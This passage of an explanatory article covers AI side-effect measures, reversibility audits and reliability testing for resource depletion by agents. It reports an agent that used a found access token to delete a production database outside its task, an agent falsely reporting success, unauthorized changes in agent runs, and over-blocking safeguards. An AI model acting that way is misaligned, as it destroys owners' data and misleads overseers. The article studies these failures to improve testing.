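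The table also shows the result with ten auxiliary jobs, which need 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units. The third column of charges uses a later version of AUP, which divides the penalty by the number of goals. The fourth uses the original scaling.

| Stock falls | Relative reachability | AUP, one job needing 3 units | AUP, ten jobs, averaged | AUP, ten jobs, original scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
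| 10 to 9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 to 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

These penalties lead to different behaviour. Suppose every unit the agent uses earns it 1 point of task reward. Under relative reachability, it uses every unit if β is below 11 and none if β is above 11, so no weight makes it use some units and keep the rest in reserve. With the single job, it uses seven units freely and then stops if λ is above 3, because the last three units would earn only 3 points. With ten jobs and the original scaling, a λ of 3.5 also makes it stop with three units left.

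The measure therefore penalizes depletion only as well as its states and auxiliary goals represent it. AUP protected a reserve of three units because the designer had included a goal that needed three. If the state records only "some left" or "none left", relative reachability doesn't penalize using the first nine of the ten units, and if the state omits the stock, it doesn't penalize using any of them. Undiscounted relative reachability also doesn't penalize heating a motor, since the motor can always cool down again, but the discounted version penalizes the time this takes.

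Unrelated damage can also change the penalty for spending a resource. Adding a vase that is either whole or broken gives 22 states. While the vase is whole, spending a unit makes two of them unreachable, and the penalty is still 0.09. Once the vase is broken, spending a unit makes only one state unreachable, which halves the penalty.

### The gridworld experiments

The original tests, from 2018 and 2019, used gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues ran the sushi and vase problems and a third in which the agent must push a box out of its way. The shortest path leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer path keeps it movable. In the table, 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the behaviour each test was built to catch. The penalty is discounted relative reachability.

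| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

An agent with no penalty did well on sushi and vase, so those two tests show how a badly chosen baseline can do harm. Only the box test shows a benefit from adding a penalty. The results are also somewhat generous, because for each penalty the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which a real designer could not look up.

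Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. Each gave a reward of 1 for completing the task and recorded a hidden penalty of 2 for a side effect, such as jamming a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. AUP with 30 random auxiliary goals avoided the penalty in all five. An ordinary learning agent failed three, and relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two. In the crate test, AUP needed only five random goals, which supports the claim that abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

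The agent that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without the model failed the test in which the agent should let itself be switched off. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses, so the comparison is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure states or goals.

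### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test built from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. The green patterns in between earn it no points, and many collapse if it disturbs them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

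To score the damage, the researchers ran each level for another 1,000 steps after the agent had finished, and did the same with an untouched copy. They averaged each run into a single picture. The score was how far the green cells in one picture would have to move to match the other, so an agent that disturbed nothing scored zero.

The first attempt at a safer agent deducted a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state. Each entry below gives the share of the task completed, then the damage to green patterns.

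| Task | No penalty | Penalty of 1.0 per cell | Penalty of 1.5 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.13 |
| Remove patterns | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.12 |
| Create, with spawners | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

In the static levels, the agent gave up a little task performance for a moderate gain in safety. In levels with spawners, it had to stop doing the task almost entirely to become safe. Even a penalty of 0.5 per cell raised the disturbance of yellow cells in the removal task from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new growth to return the level to its starting state. In a navigation task, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% and did not make the green patterns any safer.

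In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress each view of the board into one number. That number, which had no intended meaning, became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to collect this reward, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million. The table compares this agent with one trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

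| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns, easy | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% as much | 39% as many |

The last row is the most impressive, because an agent penalized for changing cells usually earned no reward there. But in two of the static tasks, that cruder penalty prevented more damage than AUP did, although the agent earned less reward. Most of these comparisons tested agents on the levels they had trained on.

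Turner and colleagues suggest that one meaningless goal worked because destroying a pattern lowers the value of a great many goals at once. This may be true of patterns and vases, but an agent can spend most of a plentiful stock before any particular goal becomes unattainable, as the single-job column shows. None of these gridworlds or SafeLife tasks gave the agent a finite supply that the task itself consumed, so they provide only indirect evidence about depletion.

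### Language-model agents

Researchers have rarely applied these measures to language-model agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes them as limited to fairly simple environments, such as gridworlds, because they need observable states. Work from 2025 and 2026 has borrowed parts of them. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline for an agent that imagines the consequences of an action before taking it.

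*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct application. It keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from a panel of smaller models, which rate each proposed action and a cautious alternative on criteria such as harm and honesty. In a text adventure played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a target of 10%, the method cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the reward fell from 54 to 49. But none of the scores estimates what the agent could still achieve later, so the penalty would reflect a depleted budget only if one of the smaller models happened to account for it.

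A language model could in principle write the missing model of the situation, with its states and actions, and a conventional program could then compute reachability. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues tested the first step in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026). Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each wrote three formal descriptions of each of nine small games. Of the 135 descriptions, 134 were mechanically valid, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average agreement was 0.366 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

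That score can penalize harmless differences, such as splitting one state into two. Relative reachability averages over states, though, so a split can change its penalty too. These were also games with known rules. A description of a real company would have to include customers' patience, and if it were left out, there would be no reference to check the description against.

### Objections and replies

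**Delayed effects.** The stepwise baseline goes back only one action, so it can miss delayed consequences. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can disable its off switch. The penalty is 1 when calculated one step ahead, but the full effect, with their discount factor of 0.996, is 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250.

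The usual reply is to add a rollout, which simulates two futures and compares them. In one, the agent takes the action and then stops. In the other, it stops immediately. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single point, nine steps later. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later steps, so a loss that begins n steps later is weighted by γⁿ.

Rollouts help, but like any other test, they have a limited horizon. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a loss that begins 460 steps later counts for about 1% of its full value. Rollouts also need a simulator that models the delayed effect. Lindner and colleagues add that the agent takes no further actions in these simulated futures, so if it is about to jump, the rollout leaves out the actions it would need to land properly.

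**Offsetting.** The stepwise baseline removes the reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt, but it also removes good reasons to undo things. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty.

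When a stock can be refilled, its owner wants the agent to undo the effect of draining it. The stepwise baseline penalizes an agent for draining a tank but gives it no credit for refilling it. AUP even penalizes the refill, because it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. In the example with one job, AUP would penalize adding a unit to a stock of 2 as much as removing one from a stock of 3.

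Lindner and colleagues propose separating the consequences of the goal, which the agent should leave in place, from all other effects, which it may undo. This requires a map of causes and effects and a clear moment when the task is complete. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise in which the agent compares an entire short plan with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then undo side effects within the plan but leave older changes in place, since other people may rely on them. Neither proposal comes with experiments.

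**When doing nothing is dangerous.** Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving along a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee if the baseline is doing nothing, because the car would then crash and spill the coffee anyway. Similarly, an agent that drives away nearly all of a business's customers counts as harmless when compared with two months of neglect, which would also have lost them.

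The natural fix is a competent default, such as a driver who stays in the lane or a caretaker who keeps the shop open. Somebody has to write that default for each task, which might take an afternoon for a delivery robot but is most of the problem for a company.

AUP can partly handle stocks that nobody represented, because it doesn't need a list of states. The agent only has to learn how well it could do on the auxiliary goals, and in SafeLife it learned this from the board itself. But these estimates can fail as bootstrapping did with policy A. If every training run ends before the tank is low, the estimates won't change as the level falls. Starting some runs with a nearly empty tank would help, but the trainer has to know about the tank to do that.

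Both measures also cover only the agent's own abilities. An agent that can find its way through a tangled program loses little by tangling it further, while the programmers who inherit the program lose a lot. Naiff and Goel describe a related gap, in which an agent penalized for its own gains in ability can create a second agent whose abilities the formula doesn't count.

Designers commonly set the penalty's weight high and reduce it until the agent begins to work. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range can be very narrow, so one reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. In SafeLife, the AUP agent worked well with a final weight of 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher weights. In the gridworld version, finishing the task ended the run and with it every auxiliary goal. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, where λ is the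 weight, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finished.

Overman and Bayati adjust the weight during use. It rises after each harmful action and falls after each harmless one, until the rate of harm settles near a target. The method has a mathematical guarantee about the average rate of harm, which is weaker when harm is reported late. It suits small, frequent harms, but could be useless for a stock that never refills, because the agent may have used it all up before anyone discovers the first loss.

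**Penalties for useful change.** A measure of how much has changed doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the size of the penalty doesn't fix this, since a heavier one only makes the system shut the plant down. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

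Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. In the ten-unit example, heavy weights on the low levels would produce a large penalty for using the last few units, which is what an owner would want. But a designer who knows enough to choose those weights could assign a value to the stock directly, as power system operators do with the charge left in a battery. An impact measure is useful mainly for stocks the designer didn't think of, and how well it works for those depends on luck in the choice of states and goals.

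### Training an agent and auditing a run

Most of these difficulties come from using the measure in training, where an agent adjusts its behaviour to lower the penalty. An evaluator can instead apply the same formula once, to a finished run. No weight is needed, because the evaluator doesn't have to trade the deviation off against the reward. Since the agent never receives the penalty, it can't freeze in response, and offsetting matters less, which makes the plain inaction baseline usable. The evaluator can also use a slow simulation that would be impractical at every step of training.

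SafeLife's own damage score works this way. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that researchers use it only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to be careful in general. The same caution applies to any audit whose results feed back into training. If developers keep the versions of an agent that score well, they are optimizing for the score, which recreates the same incentives more slowly.

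If a run with the ten-unit stock completes its task with 2 units left, the agent has put 8 of the 11 states out of reach compared with inaction. That alone doesn't show waste, because the task may have required all 8 units. But if another run completed the same task with 7 units left, the first agent used 5 units it didn't need to. Comparing the two runs distinguishes necessary effects (the broken eggs) from avoidable ones (the broken vase), as the weight was supposed to do in training.

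Researchers have also applied this idea to current agents by auditing finished runs, though without the reachability formulas. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 frontier models in 201 simulated office tasks, using fixed rules to detect changes the user had not authorized. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rules check authorization, so they would not flag an agent that used up a budget it had permission to spend. Where nobody can list the reachable states, an auditor can use learned estimates of reversibility or compare the system's state before and after the run.

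## Checking what an agent can no longer undo

Many AI agents operate software, which is easy to copy. An evaluator can save a database before and after a run and list every difference, without deciding beforehand which resources matter. The evaluator can also check whether anyone could still reverse each of the agent's actions.

### Comparing the system before and after

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use a before-and-after comparison to score agents on 224 office tasks. The agents write code to operate replicas of four services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project tracking and Google Calendar. Each run follows the same steps:

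1. The test software creates a fresh replica of the service, with the same starting data every time.
2. It copies every table in the replica's database.
3. The agent works until it declares the task finished, or reaches 40 turns or eight minutes.
4. The software copies the tables again and sorts the differences into added, deleted and changed records.
5. It checks these differences against a list of required changes, such as "one file with this name deleted".
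6. If it finds any other change, the task scores zero. The only exceptions are fields that the test's designers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

In one Box task, the agent has to find two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other "Latin_America". The list has two entries, one for the deletion and one for the tag. An agent that did both but also renamed a folder would score 0 out of 2, though it would get full marks on a test that checked only for the requested result.

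With no documentation for the services, the nine models scored between 38.0 (Llama 4 Scout) and 88.1 (DeepSeek-V3.2) out of 100. Llama 4 Scout fully completed 29% of the tasks with no stray changes, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 76%. Most of the nine were small or cheap models, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current agents. The scores also don't measure how often agents did damage, because a task can score zero either for a stray change or for achieving nothing.

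The comparison also catches agents that falsely claim to have finished. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect some files into a shared hub. It used the wrong part of Box's interface, got empty replies and reported success anyway. The tables showed that the required changes were missing.

Agent-Diff's rule against unexplained changes would flag a fall in any recorded balance that the task gave no reason to touch, although Agent-Diff wasn't designed to find depletion. Necessary spending is harder to judge. Booking a team trip, for example, has to reduce the travel budget, and a check that allows any change to that budget would pass an agent whether it spent $400 or $4,000, so the test's designer has to set an upper limit.

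Only the agent changes anything in the replicas. In a working company, other people make changes too, and any comparison with the starting state would attribute those changes to the agent. An evaluator can avoid this by running the agent on a private copy, but the customers in a copy don't react to what the agent does.

### Five classes of action

A before-and-after comparison finds damage only once it has happened. Waghmare and Sufi instead label actions in advance, so that software can stop an agent and ask for approval. They sort actions into five classes according to what it would take to recover from them.

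| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changed | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has acted on | Editing a private file that has a backup | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Placing an order that can be cancelled for a fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
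| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a user's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending a confidential document to a client | Never act without authorization |

Software treats any tool it doesn't recognize as R4. The class can also depend on how the agent uses a tool, since the same database tool may read a record or delete it.

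Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They labelled 333 R0, meaning the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible.

The labels are less certain than the definitions. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150 and agreed with the draft label for 75. Sufi agreed with 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1, Sufi kept one there and moved the other 30 to more serious classes.

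That isn't an error rate, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might already have seen the change. But R1 is the highest class in which an agent may make changes without approval, so wrongly labeling a tool R1 is the most harmful mistake. If the reviewer was right, software that relied on the draft labels would have let agents use 30 of those 31 tools without the approval those tools required.

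### When undoing erases a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works in practice. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file after the test software had saved a copy. In some versions, a colleague then edited the same file before anyone tried to undo the agent's change. They tried three ways of undoing it, with the same result in all four variants of the file:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Merge the versions |
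|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |

The same thing happened in a small database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's work deleted the row too. The database then matched its starting state, so a comparison with that state would have found nothing wrong. In Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, a command to step back by one change removed a colleague's later change and left the agent's in place.

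Recovery can also depend on details that a tool's name doesn't reveal. After closing a browser tab, the researchers could recover unsaved text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

The researchers chose these artificial cases to test particular claims, so they don't show how often recovery fails. They do show that an action can be possible to undo when the agent takes it but not an hour later, because someone has built on the result. Code is an important example. A programmer can reverse any single edit in Git, but after three months of new features, undoing an early design decision may mean removing much of the later work.

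### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and its task involved only a staging environment, a separate copy for testing.

The agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent a delete command directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database. According to Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, with no way to undo it. Deleting the same data through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo it.

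PocketOS could not repair the damage itself. The newest copy it could use was three months old, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. But Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and it recovered all the data. The deletion was therefore hard for PocketOS to recover from (R3), because recovery depended on another company.

Nobody could have predicted that from the documentation. Another customer lost data through the same interface on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about that loss, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and quoted the documentation in support. Anyone relying on the documentation would have labelled the deletion R4, which was too pessimistic for PocketOS but still the right basis for requiring approval.

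Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to its programming interface (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). If the same agent sent the same command now, its owner could reverse it. *Revisable by Design* argues more generally that better tools can make an action already taken easier to undo, while a better planner can't. The window still helps only if someone notices the loss within two days. PocketOS's customers depended on the database every day, but a company might not miss an old archive for months.

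The agent in this case made a mistake rather than using something up to pass a test, but both checks still apply. A before-and-after comparison would have shown that the database was missing, and an approval rule for irreversible actions would have stopped the command, provided the agent couldn't get round the rule with a token it found on disk.

### Estimating the way back automatically

Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a way to undo it. It uses a hand-written list of which tools reverse which, so someone has to write and maintain a label for every tool. POLAR gives each undo step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores at or near 1, a step that involves a loss such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The lowest-scoring step sets the score for the whole sequence, and POLAR blocks the action if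 that score is below 0.80. It doesn't carry out the undo sequence, so a sequence it finds may not work.

Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models did better on airline tasks, but most models did worse in the shop, where GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returning and exchanging delivered goods, although customers may reasonably ask for returns and exchanges.

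Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate comparison with one model, a version that blocked nearly every change improved the score by 0.087, about the same as the full system's 0.080. A weak agent may do better when it makes fewer changes. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show whether POLAR prevented any harm.

RL researchers had earlier tried to learn reversibility from experience. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to return to the starting state. Before each action, the second policy estimates how well it could get back afterwards. If the estimate is too low, it takes over and tries to return to the start. The researchers counted how often a person would have had to reset the environment by hand. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, their method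 eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets.

The agent can learn to avoid a bad state only after getting stuck in it or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Like relative reachability, it doesn't account for anything missing from the agent's description of the state, so a robot that comes back with an empty battery may count as having reset successfully.

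Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network to guess which of two observations from the same run came first. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, breaking it is probably irreversible. Closing a door is probably reversible if the door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse.

Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that this estimate limits the chance that the agent, behaving as it does now, will return to the earlier state. That chance is at most twice the share of pairs in which the earlier state follows the later one, so if the share is 5%, the chance is at most 10%. The estimate can be used to reduce the agent's reward for actions that are hard to reverse or to block those actions. In simple simulated tasks, the agents learned to avoid all the failures and side effects the researchers measured, even without a task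 reward.

This approach could in principle detect that a resource is running down even if nobody had specified it, as long as the agent can observe its level. A fuel gauge that only ever falls, for example, puts the observations in a fixed order. But the approach can mistake habits for irreversible changes. An agent that always visits the kitchen before the garden may learn that returning to the kitchen is impossible. The method also usually compares only observations a short time apart, and *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes it for missing longer routes back to an earlier state. A motor that warms throughout every short window could appear unable to cool, even if nine minutes of rest would cool it.

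### What these checks miss

A state comparison covers only what someone recorded. If an agent posts a false outage notice to 200 colleagues and deletes it a minute later, the message table may look the same before and after, even though people have read the notice. Pysklo and colleagues deliberately leave notifications out of their replicas because they don't affect what the agent sees. *Revisable by Design* excludes computing costs and elapsed time from the state it tracks, although nobody can recover either. Adding bills, bank balances and a log of sent messages to the snapshots would reveal some of these losses, but not whether a customer has lost patience.

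Nor does a comparison reveal dependence on passing conditions, which testers have to look for with clean restarts and later re-runs.

Labelling actions one at a time misses gradual depletion. If an agent books a trip and cancels it for a $30 fee, one cancellation is a small, compensable cost, but 40 cost $1,200. POLAR's score would be the same for both, because only the weakest step counts. Even an R0 action can use something up, since a paid search changes no company records but adds to the bill. Waghmare and Sufi suggest an approved budget for R2 actions but did not test one. It would limit the total if it covered the whole task and the software counted every charge against it.

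Resources without a price, such as people's trust, are harder to protect this way. An agent can move a meeting and then move it back, leaving the calendar exactly as it was. If it does this 15 times, the people invited may stop trusting the calendar.

Many tasks also require irreversible actions. For example, if a customer asks a company to erase their personal data, a deletion the company could reverse would not fulfill the request.

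Reversibility also doesn't measure how much harm an action does. Waghmare and Sufi stress that an action may be serious even if someone can compensate for it. A routine email to one client is R4, while a $50,000 order with a 20% cancellation fee is R2. An owner who looked only at the classes would spend time approving the email and might let the order through.

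## How to build a test that finds depletion

Depletion builds up over many actions, so a tester has to track each resource's level over a long run and work out when it will get too low for the agent to do its job. The procedure has five steps.

1. **List the stocks.** For each one, write down how to read its level, how fast it recovers, who else draws on it, and the lowest level at which work can continue. Where no gauge exists, choose a stand-in, such as repeat complaints for customers' patience.
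2. **Log them.** Take readings throughout the run, and take the same readings for a period without the agent, as a baseline.
3. **Run without resets.** Refill a stock only when the owner would refill it in real use, and charge the agent for the refill.
4. **Value the end state.** Estimate what the remaining money, equipment and customers are worth for continued use.
5. **Estimate the time to exhaustion.** If use exceeds recovery, and both stay steady, the remaining time is

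(current level − lowest usable level) / (use per day − recovery per day)

The stock that runs out first sets the limit for the whole solution.

A simple log of resource use can reveal differences between agents with the same pass rate. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, ran two agent systems on 23 prompts and measured time and memory. Both fully completed 26% of the prompts, but one typically took three times as long as the other and had 19 times the peak memory use. This is heavy use rather than depletion, because the computer can reuse the memory once the program ends.

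### A worked example

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer about 100 complaints a day for 90 days. The agent can offer vouchers from a fund that starts at $9,000 and receives $40 a day. An answer passes if the customer accepts it the same day. The shop tries two agents for ten days each and doesn't refill the fund during either trial.

| | Generous agent | Sparing agent |
|---|---|---|
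| Complaints settled | 960 of 1,000 | 930 of 1,000 |
| Vouchers issued per day | $290 | $90 |
| Net fall in the fund per day | $250 | $50 |
| Fund after ten days | $6,500 | $8,500 |
| Day the fund runs out | 36 | 180 |

The generous agent has the higher pass rate, 96% to 93%, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. But the stock log shows that it is the worse choice, because it will empty the fund on day 36 of 90. If it then settles only 60% of complaints, its average over the 90 days will be about 74%.

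The log also shows that the generous agent's better pass rate costs an extra $200 a day for three more settled complaints, or about $67 each. If settling a complaint is worth more than that to the shop, it makes sense to enlarge the fund and keep the generous agent.

Ten days of readings leave some uncertainty. If the generous agent's daily spending varies with a standard deviation of $60, its fund will probably run out between day 32 and day 41. With the same variation, the sparing agent's fund should last until at least day 101, so the shop can accept that agent for 90 days without waiting for the fund to run out.

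This range holds only if spending stays steady. If customers learn that they can get a voucher by complaining, and the generous agent's spending rises by $10 a day after the trial, the fund will be empty around day 29. A tester can look for this trend by comparing spending in the first and second halves of the log.

A straight-line projection is also wrong for a stock that recovers faster as it runs down. In the earlier motor example, projecting from the first 20 seconds would predict that both gaits overheat within seven minutes, although the gentler one never does. For stocks like this, the tester needs a model with a steady state.

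### What a thousand clean runs prove

An agent that fails with probability p on each run has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent runs without failing. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when no failures have occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but can't claim a rate of zero. For an agent with no failures in 1,000 runs, the limit is about 0.3%.

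The runs have to be independent, but an agent's runs often aren't. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on customer-service tasks for a shop. The model succeeded in 61% of single attempts, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded in all eight on only about 2% of tasks. The failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks, so running ten tasks a hundred times each gives much less information than running a thousand different tasks.

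The bound also applies only to runs of the length tested. A thousand fresh 20-second runs add up to 5.6 hours, but none shows what happens after 20 seconds. The walking robot that overheated after seven minutes could have passed all of them.

Adding the hours together would make sense if the risk of failure were constant. Then 5.6 hours without a failure would put the upper limit at 0.54 failures an hour. Even then, the tester could claim only that the robot had at least a 58% chance of surviving an hour.

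### Failure rates that rise

A survival curve gives the share of runs still working after each length of time. The failure rate, or hazard, is the risk that a run still working will fail in the next moment. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, compares quality to a snapshot taken at the start of use and reliability to a motion picture.

The chapter's example is a car's fuel pump that runs for 800 hours a year. The share of pumps that have failed after t hours is

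1 − e^(−(t/8,000)^1.5)

About 30% of the pumps fail within five years. An exponent of 1 would mean a constant failure rate, and a larger one means the rate rises with age. With 1.5, about 3% of pumps fail in the first year, while nearly 10% of those that reach the fifth year fail during it. A tester who watched for one year and assumed a constant rate would predict that 15% fail within five years, half the true figure. Depletion can be far more abrupt, as with the shop's fund, which causes no failures for 35 days and then a great many.

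Some runs will still be working when the tester has to stop them. The standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the share of runs still under observation that survive each time a failure occurs, then multiplies those shares together. Suppose two of ten runs fail in the second hour, the tester stops four healthy ones in the third, and one of the remaining four fails in the fourth. The estimated survival is 8/10 × 3/4, or 60%. Counting the stopped runs as successes would give 70%, and discarding them would give 50%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to language models, measuring the step at which an agent makes a claim that ends its episode, with a cut-off at step 20.

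Pooling different tasks can hide a rising failure rate. Suppose half the tasks have a constant 50% risk of failure each hour and the other half a constant 1%. Most runs of the riskier tasks fail early, so the average failure rate among surviving runs drops from about 26% in the first hour to 11% in the third, although no task has become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that curves of success against task length can't show how the risk changes within a task, but repeated runs can. A tester looking for depletion should therefore run the same task many times from the same starting state.

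A rising failure rate does not prove depletion, because uncorrected mistakes can also produce one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that has no resource to use up. The agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step, and each step with an error in place has a 5% chance of ending in failure. If the agent never corrects itself, its failure rate starts at zero and climbs towards 3% a step, and only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. Giving it a 25% chance per step of correcting the error raises survival to about 60%. A tester can tell the two causes apart by repeating the run with an unlimited supply of the resource. If the failure rate still rises, depletion is not the cause.

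### Speeding up the test

Engineers who can't wait for a product to wear out use accelerated testing. The simplest form is to use the product more each week than a customer would. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* gives the example of a washing machine that a household runs for six hours a week. A laboratory that runs it continuously gets the same amount of use 28 times as fast.

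The other form increases the stress, such as by using heavier loads. A guide from the standards organization ASTM warns that this is valid only if the mechanism that causes failure at high stress also limits the product's life in normal use. Minitab's *Data considerations for Accelerated Life Testing* gives the example of a paper egg carton. Several thousand pounds of pressure crush it almost at once, which reveals little about how it holds up under a normal load.

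Both forms have equivalents for AI agents. The shop could replay 90 days of complaints in an afternoon. This would work for the fund if the tester also sped up the daily payments into it, but not for customers' patience, because people need time to notice that the same fault has come back. Continuous use can also make a recoverable stock look worse than it is, for example when a motor that normally cools between jobs is kept running.

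A smaller starting stock is often the better choice. With $900 in the fund, the generous agent would run out in under four days instead of 36. But an agent that checks the balance before offering a voucher might become more careful when it sees $900. It would then pass the shortened test even though it overspends from a full fund. Short trials from two starting levels, such as $900 and $9,000, would show whether the rate of spending depends on the balance.

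### Removing the resets

Sharma and colleagues built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks, to measure how well agents learn when resets are rare. In their formal model, the environment resets with probability ε at each step, so an agent runs for 1/ε steps on average between resets. In the benchmark, resets came every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, at least a hundred times less often than in ordinary training.

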